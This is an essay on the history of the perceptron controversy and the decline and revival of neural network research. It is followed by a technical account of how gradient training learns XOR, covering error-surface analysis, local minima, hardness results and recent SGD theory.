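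Much of the evidence about what happened comes from a doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). It drew on interviews with Minsky, Papert, several of their opponents and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the perceptron. Most of the events were more than 20 years old by then, and some memories were wrong. Bernard Widrow of Stanford recalled that his colleague Marcian Hoff left for Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was founded in 1968. The papers and books of the 1960s are more reliable, and they are enough to rule out parts of the story.

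### What researchers knew before 1969

McCulloch and Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any finite expression of propositional logic, including XOR. By the early 1960s, engineers working on threshold logic were routinely designing circuits from these units.

Rosenblatt's 1962 book contains a more general theorem about his own machines. For any way of sorting the patterns on a finite retina into two classes, some perceptron with one layer of association units can do the sorting. The construction gives each pattern its own association unit, like the lookup table described earlier. Rosenblatt himself blamed the excessive size of perceptrons on the need for separate association units for "every possible sensory field".

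XOR had appeared in print as an example by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used it in a review of self-organising systems. The review appeared in the same volume of an engineering journal as Minsky's well-known survey *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*. Hawkins explained that a single layer can compute AND but not XOR, and that the share of functions it can compute becomes vanishingly small as the number of inputs grows. He added that several layers can compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

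Rosenblatt was also open about what his machine could not do. It classified figures by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it treated a square on the left and a square on the right as unrelated. He tried to solve this with a second layer of association units, each collecting signals from units that detected the same feature in different places. His 1962 book ends with a list of 15 open problems. He described the first 12 as "mopping-up" operations, but called two others, separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations, the most baffling obstacles to further progress. Olazaran points out that the figure-background problem is close to the connectedness problem, Minsky and Papert's most striking example of a hard task, which appeared in *Perceptrons* seven years later.

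### The missing training rule

The perceptron rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with a target. The training examples supply targets for the output unit but not for hidden units. When the network's answer is wrong, a learning rule therefore needs some other way to determine which hidden units to change and in which direction. Threshold units make this harder because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output the same, so there is no way to tell from the output whether the change helped.

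Widrow's group found a partial solution. Their Adaline was a single trainable threshold unit, and their Madaline ("many Adalines") connected several of these to an output unit with fixed weights. Because the designers knew what the output unit did, they could work out which Adalines to correct after a mistake. Two Adalines feeding a fixed AND unit can represent XOR, so a network with a trainable hidden layer that could represent XOR existed by the early 1960s.

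The difficulty came when both layers were adjustable. Widrow described a procedure for this case in 1962. After a mistake, the machine first tried to correct its answer by changing as few first-layer units as possible, choosing those that could switch most easily. It adjusted the second layer only if no such change worked. Widrow reported success with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but the procedure had no guarantee like the perceptron convergence theorem. The group could not turn it into a general method, despite what Widrow described to Olazaran as repeated attempts.

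The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran into the same problem. Its machine, Minos, also had trainable units whose votes were combined in a fixed way. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in a 1965 textbook that no efficient procedure was known for training the first layer and the strength of the votes together. Charles Rosen, another member, said everybody was aware of the problem.

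Two publications from the 1960s have since been said to solve it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who worked in Soviet Ukraine, with the first working method for training deep networks, in 1965. Their units were polynomials, typically quadratics in two inputs. The method fitted many such units to the data by regression, kept those that did best on separate test data, and used their outputs as the inputs of the next layer. This does train networks with many layers, but it finishes each layer before starting the next, so it doesn't use the final error to adjust the earlier layers. XOR would not have tested the method, because a single quadratic unit includes the product x₁x₂ and can compute XOR by itself.

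Shun-ichi Amari's method is closer to the modern one. In 1967 he proposed training classifiers by gradient descent on one example at a time, including classifiers for data that no hyperplane separates. Schmidhuber also cites an experiment by one of Amari's students on a five-layer network with two trainable layers. Amari described the experiment in a Japanese book in 1968. Both claims to priority have merit, but neither method came into common use for training threshold networks, and the American groups still regarded the problem as unsolved.

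The mathematics of backpropagation was also available elsewhere. Yuxi Liu's essay *The Backstory of Backpropagation* traces it to the adjoint method, which control theorists used in the 1950s to calculate how each earlier decision affects a final cost. Liu writes that the method needed only a slight generalisation. A designer of threshold networks would first have had to replace the jump in each unit's output with a smooth curve, so that there was a slope to calculate, and two of the people who could have done this were among those who gave up.

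### Two groups leave the field

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1958 | ONR announces its support for the perceptron at a press conference |
| 1961 | Hawkins uses XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer |
| 1963 | Papert arrives at MIT and begins the study of perceptrons with Minsky |
| 1965–66 | Widrow's group turns to adaptive filters and antennas |
| 1966 | Funding for Minos runs out, and the SRI group turns to robotics |
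| 1967 | Minsky and Papert publish their first theorems |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| 1970 | H. D. Block, Rosenblatt's colleague at Cornell, reviews the book |
| July 1971 | Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday |
| 1986 | Backpropagation becomes widely known |

Two of the three main American groups had thus stopped working on neural networks about three years before the book came out. Widrow said his group had changed direction because it had failed to train several layers, and because the rule it had invented for Adalines worked very well elsewhere. The rule was used in antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal, and later in modems and in devices that cancel echoes on telephone lines.

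The group at SRI was running out of both money and ideas. Nilsson thought it had gone about as far as it could with neural networks, and Rosen recalled that each small advance was getting harder and no longer looked worth the effort. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach it LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. The group then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements.

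Minsky and Papert may still have influenced these decisions, because their arguments were circulating long before they finished the book. Minsky had debated Rosenblatt in public since the late 1950s, and he had been a consultant to the SRI group, which knew what he thought of perceptrons. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that this criticism had an effect by the mid-1960s. But none of the criticism depended on XOR, which they had all known about for years and knew how to get around.

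### Who stopped paying, and when

Rosenblatt's group was the only major one left, and his search for money had already failed. He wanted to build large machines, which required a grant on the scale of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Marvin Denicoff, who helped run ONR's programme in the 1960s, said ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Denicoff thought the work looked too much like traditional science and did not promise a large practical return.

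Marshall Yovits, who had earlier funded Rosenblatt through ONR, gave a different explanation. He said people were losing interest because the perceptron worked in a simple way but seemed to lead nowhere, and he doubted that a bigger one would have helped, given the electronics of the time. Rosenblatt also never received a military security clearance, which Yovits attributed to Rosenblatt's part in a peace movement at the time of the Korean War, but ONR supported him anyway.

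Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's division of biological sciences, remembered larger sums. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death, he said Rosenblatt had once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, which had "melted like summer snow". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that required military research to have a direct military use. O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's unless it includes grants for Rosenblatt's other work. By the late 1960s, Rosenblatt was also studying whether memories could pass from one rat to another and how to detect planets around other stars. In both accounts, Rosenblatt lost funding because agencies changed what they wanted from the research they paid for. Growth in American science funding had been slowing since about 1965.

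Competition for money played a part in the writing of *Perceptrons*. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and wrote that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading practical applications. Minsky told Olazaran that researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines that did not seem to be going anywhere. When asked whether ARPA had refused to fund neural networks, however, he called the story a myth and said that the field had run out of good ideas. These statements establish a motive, but they do not show that the book caused anyone to lose a grant, and the officials' dates suggest that it came too late to have caused Rosenblatt to lose his.

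### What the book changed

The first reviewers disagreed about the book's purpose. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, reviewed it for *Science* in 1969 under the title *A Step toward the Understanding of Information Processes* and saw it as a contribution to a general theory of computation. Block read it as an attack on a research programme and replied for Rosenblatt's side in 1970.

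Block objected that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, though he did not dispute the theorems. Rosenblatt had begun with the simplest perceptron because he could prove something about it, and enthusiasts were more interested in machines with several layers, feedback, and connections within a layer. Block also questioned the choice of tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or an even number of dots. The two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons*, one connected and one not, are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Failing at such tasks may be the correct behavior for a model of human perception.

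This answer works well for a brain model but poorly for an engineering project, since a machine that sorts photographs gains nothing by sharing human weaknesses. It also leaves the main problem unsolved. Block listed papers that made multilayer perceptrons look promising, but he conceded that work on them had been difficult and that the mathematical tools to analyse them were still missing.

In a 1971 progress report to their funders, Minsky and Papert went beyond what they had proved. They wrote that practically nothing was known about what Gamba perceptrons, whose features are themselves threshold units, could compute, but that they believed these machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Their own 1967 construction for parity is evidence against this belief. Anyone at a funding agency who read only the report would have formed a more pessimistic view of hidden layers than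 the published proofs supported.

Researchers disagreed about the book's effect. Widrow considered its results correct but "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had worked on. Stephen Grossberg, a neural network theorist who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote that everyone who managed to stay in the field could attest to Minsky and Papert's dampening influence. Minsky himself told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book, that the book had "put a stop to those", and that ten years had passed without another significant paper.

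Neural network research did not stop in the 1970s. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States developed networks that store and recall associations. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how orderly maps form between layers of neurons, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Amari continued their research in Japan. When James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council in 1973, computer models of the nervous system were one of his three main categories. But attempts to build intelligent machines out of neural networks had nearly disappeared, above all in the United States.

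Minsky, a co-author of *Perceptrons*, may have delayed the solution in one case. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, had worked out a form of backpropagation by the early 1970s. His committee found the work too complicated and told him to talk to someone reputable, so he went to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. Werbos recalled telling him that the firing of real neurons varies continuously, so one can calculate derivatives and get around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. In Werbos's account, Minsky replied that every modeller knew neurons were all-or-nothing, and that the idea was not promising.

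Minsky remembered the idea too, bringing it up in his interview with Olazaran when asked about something else and recalling Werbos's name with a little help. He had not considered the method practical, because it was slow and because such methods usually get stuck where no small change brings an improvement. Werbos recast his method for forecasting and completed his thesis in 1974. Liu writes that Werbos's attempts to publish the method were then frustrated until about 1982. Liu also judges that Seppo Linnainmaa "has priority but no paternity": he described the underlying calculation in 1970, but in a master's thesis that was written in Finnish and never published.

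The meeting with Werbos is the closest thing to direct evidence that the dispute held the field back, though it is evidence about Minsky's judgement more than about any theorem. The book's claim that more layers would be sterile was only a guess, but the book's reputation made it more persuasive.

### Rival explanations

One common explanation is that Rosenblatt brought the reaction on himself by promising too much. After the 1958 press conference, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The simulated perceptron in the demonstration had only learned to report whether a square was on the left or the right, which it did correctly in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had himself written of a machine "capable of having original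 ideas".

Overselling does not explain why only one side suffered for it, though it surely annoyed his rivals. In 1970, *Life* magazine printed a prediction, attributed to Minsky, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Rosen, whose robot featured in the same article, thought the article contained a lot of rubbish but was pleased with the attention.

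Olazaran's explanation is sociological. He argues that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, because the losing side can always find a reasonable objection. A controversy ends when one side has gathered so much support that objecting becomes impractical, and afterwards the winners' interpretation is treated as fact. He applies this to the step from "single-layer perceptrons have severe limits" to "neural networks are not worth pursuing". That step was accepted without proof because symbolic AI was growing stronger. It had ARPA funding and used digital computers, which were improving every year.

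The early symbolic researchers also gained from having no rival. In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of the first major collection of AI papers, saying the field's progress was "barely discernible". Newell and Herbert Simon later counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their theory that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. The belief that *Perceptrons* had ruled out neural networks was useful to them, whether or not anyone had checked what the book proved.

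This explains well how the official version formed, but it is less convincing about why people left. Olazaran adopts the principle that one side's technical superiority can never cause a controversy to end, because that superiority is only established when the controversy ends. This rules out in advance the explanation most of his witnesses gave. Widrow, Nilsson and Rosen all said they had tried to train more than one layer and failed. They might have persisted with more money or more allies, but the obstacle would have existed even without symbolic AI.

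Papert mocks the official version by telling it as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, lived happily together until a rich lord called DARPA (ARPA's later name) came to court. The jealous artificial sister sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the other. They came back with the heart of a pig, meaning a proof about one-layer machines, and everyone took it for the heart of Snow White. Papert admits the hostility, but says that the aim was to find out which tasks a perceptron is good for, and that more than half of the book describes surprising things perceptrons can do. He blames the misreading on a culture in AI that looked for a single mechanism behind all intelligence. People in such a culture take a careful account of what a mechanism can and cannot do as a condemnation of it.

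The results on convexity and circles support his description of the book. His defence fits less well with the word "sterile" and with the 1971 report, in which he and Minsky made the kind of general judgement about a class of machines that he later deplored.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who made backpropagation famous in 1986, concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines had been misplaced. Minsky and Papert replied in an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. They wrote that progress had nearly stopped before 1969 for lack of an adequate theory, and they argued in a new epilogue that the successes of 1986 were on small problems and might not carry over to large ones. They are right about the timing for the Stanford groups, but it is doubtful that a lack of theory was the cause, because a training rule restarted the work and the theory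 of why it succeeds is still incomplete.

Later writers have been kinder to the book than the connectionists of 1986 were. Jordan Pollack titled his 1989 review of the expanded edition *No Harm Intended*. Léon Bottou, who wrote the foreword to a 2017 reissue, admired its rigour but remarked that it does not make the perceptron look very good.

Liu puts more weight on scale. In Liu's view, the neural networks of the 1960s failed because nobody could make them larger and more capable, and they recovered when backpropagation made that possible. Minsky and Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons*, disagreed about whether the computers of 1970 were good enough for backpropagation. Minsky thought they were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert wrote that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s could have been done in 1970 "with ease".

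Papert is clearly right about XOR. The best-known run presented examples to the network 2,232 times, and each presentation takes a few hundred arithmetic operations in such a small network. The IBM 704 that simulated the perceptron in 1958 could do around 10,000 of these operations a second, so it could have finished the run within a few minutes. Slow hardware therefore did not stop anyone from showing that a hidden layer can learn XOR, though it may have prevented useful applications.

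Neural network research remained relatively strong in Europe through the 1970s, even though the same theorems applied there. This suggests that local conditions, such as ARPA's preference for symbolic AI, contributed more to the American decline than the theorems did. The comparison is imperfect, because European researchers mostly wanted to explain brains and behaviour, so their models did not have to outperform computer programs at classifying pictures.

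The evidence therefore suggests that *Perceptrons* played a limited role in the decline. The decline began because several groups had failed to solve a training problem and funders wanted applications, and it was far advanced by 1966. The book gave researchers who had already left the field a respectable reason to stay away, and it probably discouraged newcomers. The number of newcomers it discouraged is unknown because there are few records of people who never entered the field.

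The revival also had several causes. By the time backpropagation became known, John Hopfield had attracted physicists to the field with a network modelled on magnetic materials, and Hinton and colleagues had trained hidden units by another method, the Boltzmann machine. Computing was cheaper, and researchers in symbolic AI were having trouble with speech and common sense. Papert told Olazaran that he did not believe backpropagation had made the difference, because everybody had long known about improving a machine in small steps. But Widrow and Rosenblatt had also known about small steps and had not found a way to apply them to a hidden layer.

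### How XOR became the shorthand

In the 1960s, XOR was a textbook illustration, and even Block's reply of 1970 argued about parity and connectedness instead.

XOR seems to have taken on this role when neural network research revived in the 1980s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used it in 1986 to explain why networks need hidden units, and then made it the first problem that their networks learned. Two years later, Papert used their XOR network, which he nicknamed Exor, as his example for judging the whole movement. He remarked that the task "happens" to be one that a one-layer net cannot do. By 1991, Olazaran was using XOR to explain the parity theorem. Teachers may well have used the example in this way earlier, so the practice became prominent in 1986 but did not necessarily begin then.

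XOR was a better example for the connectionists than the alternatives. It fits in a table with four rows, and it is the smallest task on which a single-layer network fails and a network with a hidden layer succeeds, so it shows both what the early networks could not do and what the later ones could. Connectedness would have been a poor example because the connectionists had not shown that their networks could learn it. Choosing XOR also made Minsky and Papert's theorem about parity look like a puzzle that a student can solve.

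In an online discussion, someone posting under Minsky's name complains that critics have not read *Perceptrons*, and insists that the book did more than show that parity is not linearly separable. It is plausible but not certain that Minsky wrote the comment, since the writer uses "we" when discussing the book and cites page numbers. The writer also correctly points out that backpropagation refutes none of the book's theorems, because they concern whether suitable weights exist and not how to find them.

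The same comment contains a false, admittedly unproved conjecture that a loop-free network cannot recognise connectedness unless it has about as many layers as the retina has points. Far fewer layers are enough if the network starts with one unit for each pair of squares, which is on if the two are black and adjacent. Two more layers can find pairs joined by a path of up to two steps, by testing whether some third square is linked to both. Each repetition doubles the maximum path length, to four steps, then eight and so on. On a retina of 100 by 100 squares, no path needs more than 10,000 steps, so 14 doublings are enough, or about 30 layers in all. The network is extremely large, with up to a trillion units in some layers, but its size grows as a fixed power of the number of squares, not exponentially.

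People who wanted to believe in neural networks could point out that Exor had learned a task the old perceptron could not, and people who didn't could point out how slowly it had learned. Papert thought both groups were judging the network when they should have been studying the task. He asked why XOR took 2,232 presentations, and which tasks the same network would learn faster or more slowly.

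## Does gradient training find a solution to XOR?

Gradient training usually finds a solution to XOR, but it starts slowly because neither input alone carries any information about the answer. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reported the run that Papert asked about, which took 2,232 presentations, or 558 sweeps through the four examples.

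### One step of backpropagation

Most of the 1986 networks used the logistic function instead of a hard threshold. This function, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has slope f(s)(1 − f(s)).

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units with outputs h₁ and h₂, and one output unit with output y. Each unit also has a bias, a weight on a constant input of 1. If the target is t, the error is ½(t − y)². After computing y, the procedure gives every unit an error signal, starting at the output:

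output unit: δ = (t − y) × y(1 − y),
hidden unit j: δⱼ = δ × vⱼ × hⱼ(1 − hⱼ).

Here vⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output. Each weight then changes by η × (error signal of the receiving unit) × (value sent along the connection), where η is the learning rate. The second formula gives hidden units the correction that the perceptron rule lacked.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the input is 11, so the target is 0. With the starting weights below, the hidden units output 0.622 and 0.378, and the network outputs 0.561.

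| Connection | Weight before | Value sent | Error signal | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 to output | 1 | 0.622 | −0.138 | 0.957 |
| Hidden 2 to output | −1 | 0.378 | −0.138 | −1.026 |
| Output bias | 0 | 1 | −0.138 | −0.069 |
| x₁ to hidden 1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.032 | 0.284 |
| x₂ to hidden 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.032 | 0.184 |
| Hidden 1 bias | 0 | 1 | −0.032 | −0.016 |
| x₁ to hidden 2 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.032 | −0.384 |
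| x₂ to hidden 2 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.032 | −0.084 |
| Hidden 2 bias | 0 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The step lowers the output for 11 from 0.561 to 0.529, as it should. It also lowers the output for 10 from 0.543 to 0.513, although the target for 10 is 1. The next training step on 10 will undo most of the progress on 11.

### The flat start

This cancellation is almost complete when the weights are small. The XOR targets average ½ whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of x₂. The best linear fit therefore outputs ½ for every input. Its errors for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are −½, ½, ½ and −½. These add up to zero over all four examples, over the two with x₁ on, and over the two with x₂ on, so no small change to the linear fit reduces the total error.

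A logistic unit with small weights is nearly linear. It helps with XOR only through its interaction, its departure from a weighted sum of the inputs. For a hidden unit with bias w₀ and weights w₁ and w₂, the interaction is approximately

−w₁w₂(2w₀ + w₁ + w₂)/16.

If all three weights are 0.1, the interaction is −0.00025, and the small output weight reduces its effect further. Training from small weights therefore soon brings every output close to 1/2, then makes hardly any visible progress until the interaction has grown.

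The point where all weights are zero is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some nearby points have higher error and others lower. In the network with one hidden unit and direct connections, reversing the sign of the hidden unit's output weight turns an increase in error into a decrease. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, started training at this point. When they summed the corrections over all four examples before updating the weights, the weights never changed. When they updated the weights after each example, the network left the saddle point and reached almost zero error, because the corrections cancel only when summed.

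Training can also fail if two hidden units start with the same weights, because they then receive the same error signals and stay identical. Together they can compute no more than a single hidden unit, which cannot produce XOR without direct connections from the inputs to the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams avoided this problem by starting with small random weights.

### The 1986 experiments

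Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times. They used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 because a logistic unit cannot output exactly 0 or 1 with finite weights. Some networks had one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, while others had two hidden units and no direct connections.

The run of 558 sweeps used one hidden unit and a learning rate of 0.5. The hidden unit learned to turn on when both inputs were off, and then turned the output off. The direct connections turned the output off when both inputs were on. This reverses the hand-built network, in which the hidden unit detects when both inputs are on.

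Only two runs failed. Both used two hidden units and ended in the same state, in which the network was right on 00 and 10 but output 0.5 for 01 and 11. In one of these runs, the network had been trained on each pattern 6,587 times at a learning rate of 0.25, and further training only made the weights larger. A learning rate of 0.5 or more was enough to get the network out of this state.

Yves Chauvin found that networks with two hidden units took an average of about 245 presentations to learn XOR, while networks with 32 took about 120. With eight hidden units, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 to 68, but higher rates made training unstable.

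The group also trained networks on parity with up to eight inputs. With four inputs and four hidden units, one run took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The network learned the alternating-sign design described earlier, with hidden units that counted how many inputs were off. Rumelhart and his co-authors had not thought of that design before their networks learned it.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) concluded that local minima, which had seemed a fatal problem, were irrelevant to a wide variety of tasks. Only two of their hundreds of XOR runs failed, which supports the conclusion for XOR, at least with their choice of starting weights. Kolen and Pollack later found that backpropagation is extremely sensitive to that choice. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, cites experiments by Hirose and colleagues in which every run failed when the starting weights lay within ±0.05,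 none failed when they lay within ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed when they lay within ±5. Bland could not reproduce an effect that strong. The pattern is still plausible, because the error surface is flat near zero and logistic units hardly respond to small changes when their weights are large.

### Does XOR have local minima?

Researchers argued for the next decade about whether failed runs had ended in local minima. They disagreed partly about what "local minimum" meant. In the weak sense, it is a point with no lower error nearby, so every point on a flat valley floor counts. At a strict local minimum, every other nearby point has higher error. A saddle point is neither, but training can stall near one for so long that it seems to have reached a minimum.

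Blum (1989), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, announced a proof that XOR networks have a manifold, or continuous family, of local minima with nonzero error. According to Bland, these are points where the two hidden units have equal weights to the output, and Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers later proved that they are saddle points rather than local minima.

For the network with one hidden unit and direct connections, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers classified every point where the error has zero slope as either a minimum with zero error or a saddle. The minima form a three-dimensional region in the seven-dimensional space of weights, so none is a strict minimum. For almost any weights into the hidden unit, the other four weights can be chosen to fit all four targets exactly. The exceptions are w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 0, where the two inputs do not interact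 in the hidden unit's output.

They also concluded that training reaches a solution with probability one, since the saddle points fill no volume. That reason alone is not sufficient, because a single point can trap a whole interval of starting values. For example, gradient descent on the curve x³ from a small positive x converges to 0, even though the curve is lower at negative x.

Researchers took longer to settle whether the network with two hidden units and no direct connections has local minima. Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, examined paths by which training could escape from a supposed minimum and proved that the network has no local minima. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, used the weak definition and found regions of local minima, but only where a hidden unit is saturated for at least two of the four patterns.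 A saturated unit outputs exactly 0 or 1, which a logistic unit does only in the limit of infinite weights. From every finite point, a path of steadily decreasing error leads to a solution. Rounding in a computer can make a unit saturate at finite weights, which explains why experiments with higher numerical precision found fewer "local minima".

Gradient training can stall even when a path that never goes uphill leads to a solution. Bland started backpropagation from 2,744 points, one for each combination of functions that the three units can compute. About 85% of the runs stalled on plateaus or in long trenches. A search program could connect every stalled point to a solution by a path that never went uphill, but the path was usually curved and often began almost at right angles to the direction of steepest descent. Bland chose the starting points to cover the whole error surface, so 85%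 is not the failure rate for ordinary small random weights.

An XOR network with three hidden units can have local minima with nonzero error. Researchers believed they had proved this impossible for any network with one hidden unit fewer than it has training patterns, and XOR has four patterns. In *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) gave a counterexample, a whole region of such minima, and showed that the earlier proof works only under an unusual definition of local minimum. Extra hidden units made Chauvin's runs faster on average, but they do not guarantee an error surface without these minima.

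Changing the error function can also create minima where training gets stuck. Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, added a penalty on large weights and searched numerically for points of zero slope in the network with two hidden units. Counting solutions that differ only by symmetry as one, they found 44 saddles and 17 minima, and only four of the minima classified all four patterns correctly. One likely reason is that the penalty creates minima in regions where the error would otherwise keep falling as the weights grow. In a similar study, *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found that the numbers of minima and saddles grow rapidly with network size.

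A network can have a bad local minimum even without hidden layers. *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1989) gives 125 binary examples for which a single logistic unit with four inputs has such a minimum.

### Why training three units can be hard

In 1988, Avrim Blum (not the Blum of the 1989 paper) and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with n inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit has weights that fit every example in a given labelled list. This makes training seem hopeless, because a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

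The proof starts from an NP-complete problem: deciding whether n items can be divided into two groups so that no set on a given list falls entirely into one group. Each item becomes an input. The examples require an output of 1 when all inputs are off, 0 when exactly one input is on, and 1 when the inputs that are on form a listed set. A few more examples force the output unit to compute AND.

If some weights fit, each item on its own must turn off at least one hidden unit, and we can group each item by a unit it turns off. These groups split every listed set. Each hidden unit is on when no input is on, so any item that turns it off must lower its sum. If all the items in a listed set turned off the same unit, together they would lower its sum even further and the unit would stay off, but both hidden units must be on for a listed set. Conversely, any division that splits every listed set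 gives weights that fit.

XOR is almost the smallest case of this construction. One listed set with two items produces the examples 00, 10, 01 and 11 with outputs 1, 0, 0 and 1, which is the complement of XOR. The solution is to put the two items in different groups. The difficulty comes from many overlapping sets of three or more items, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that training on four examples with two inputs will be hard. The theorem also concerns worst-case data and a network with exactly two hidden units. A larger network can fit any consistent list of examples by acting as a lookup table.

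### Two relevant inputs among many

With two inputs, the four training examples cover every possible case, so there is nothing to generalise to. The modern version has n random inputs of −1 or +1, and the label is the XOR of two of them, which the learner has to identify.

Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that ordinary training can learn XOR. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at the same time, using a new batch of random examples at each step. With n inputs, training needs n times a power of log n examples. A kernel method needs about n² because it gives the same weight to each of the roughly n²/2 products of two inputs. Any method that, like this one, works equally well however the input space is rotated needs at least about n examples, so Glasgow's result is nearly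 optimal. Earlier proofs with similar numbers of examples had changed the network or the training procedure, or had specified which coordinates to use.

The network again starts near a saddle point. A hidden unit's random weight vector has only about 1/√n of its length in the useful direction. If the first two inputs are the relevant ones, that direction is x₁ − x₂ for a unit with a positive output weight and x₁ + x₂ for a unit with a negative output weight.

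In the first phase, the network's output is close to zero, so the hidden units hardly affect one another. Two examples that differ only in that both relevant bits are flipped have the same label. If a hidden unit is on for both examples, their effects on its two relevant weights cancel, and if it is off for both, neither has an effect. Only pairs for which the flip switches the unit on or off contribute. Such pairs become more common in proportion to the size of the relevant weights, so the useful component grows exponentially. It has to grow by a factor of about √n, which takes time proportional to log n. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 therefore only roughly doubles the length of this phase.

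The second phase begins when the relevant weights dominate in at least a tenth of the hidden units for each of the four combinations of the relevant bits. A unit with large relevant weights gets a larger output weight, which makes its relevant weights grow faster, so these units outgrow the rest. The network also learns fastest on whichever combination it handles worst, which evens out its performance across the four. Glasgow's proof relies on training both layers together, because without the feedback between them the useless units might grow just as fast.

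The proof requires batches of more than n examples and describes what happens as n grows, so it does not predict how many steps a particular network will take.

Small starting weights can also help a network generalize, which is a different reason for using them than in 1986. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks on XOR with two angles as inputs, each counting as 1 on one half of its circle and 0 on the other. They left part of the input space out of the training data. Networks with small starting weights learned to ignore the irrelevant coordinates and classified the missing part correctly, while networks with large starting weights fitted the training data but got the missing part wrong.

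### Data with no gap between the classes

Inputs of −1 and +1 leave a gap between the two classes. Glasgow did not know how to extend the second phase to normally distributed inputs, which can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If the four combinations became unbalanced, the relevant weights might grow in the wrong direction.

In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) extended the result to n independent normal inputs, where the label depends on whether the first two have the same sign. The network and training procedure are essentially Glasgow's. With these inputs, hidden units grow at different rates, so Braun and Imaizumi group them into four blocks by the direction each unit is most closely aligned with. They show that the blocks stay nearly balanced through the first phase of training.

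Their theorem again needs only n times a power of log n examples, but its bound on the average loss is proportional to 1/√(log log n). This expression shrinks very slowly, from about 0.62 for a million inputs to 0.43 for 10¹⁰⁰. A second, more informative result is that, with high probability, the trained network correctly classifies a new example if both relevant inputs are more than some fixed distance from zero. In their simulations, the four blocks formed as predicted and the remaining mistakes lay very close to the boundary.

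### When a shortcut is available

XOR is slow to learn because no single input predicts the label on its own. If the data contain an unrelated input that usually agrees with the label, training can use that input from the first step. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds such a shortcut to Glasgow's setting. The label is still the XOR of the first two inputs, but a third input matches it in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

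The theorem assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log n as n grows, so the exceptions become rare. After about as many steps as XOR alone would require, the network has learned to copy the third input, and its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees.

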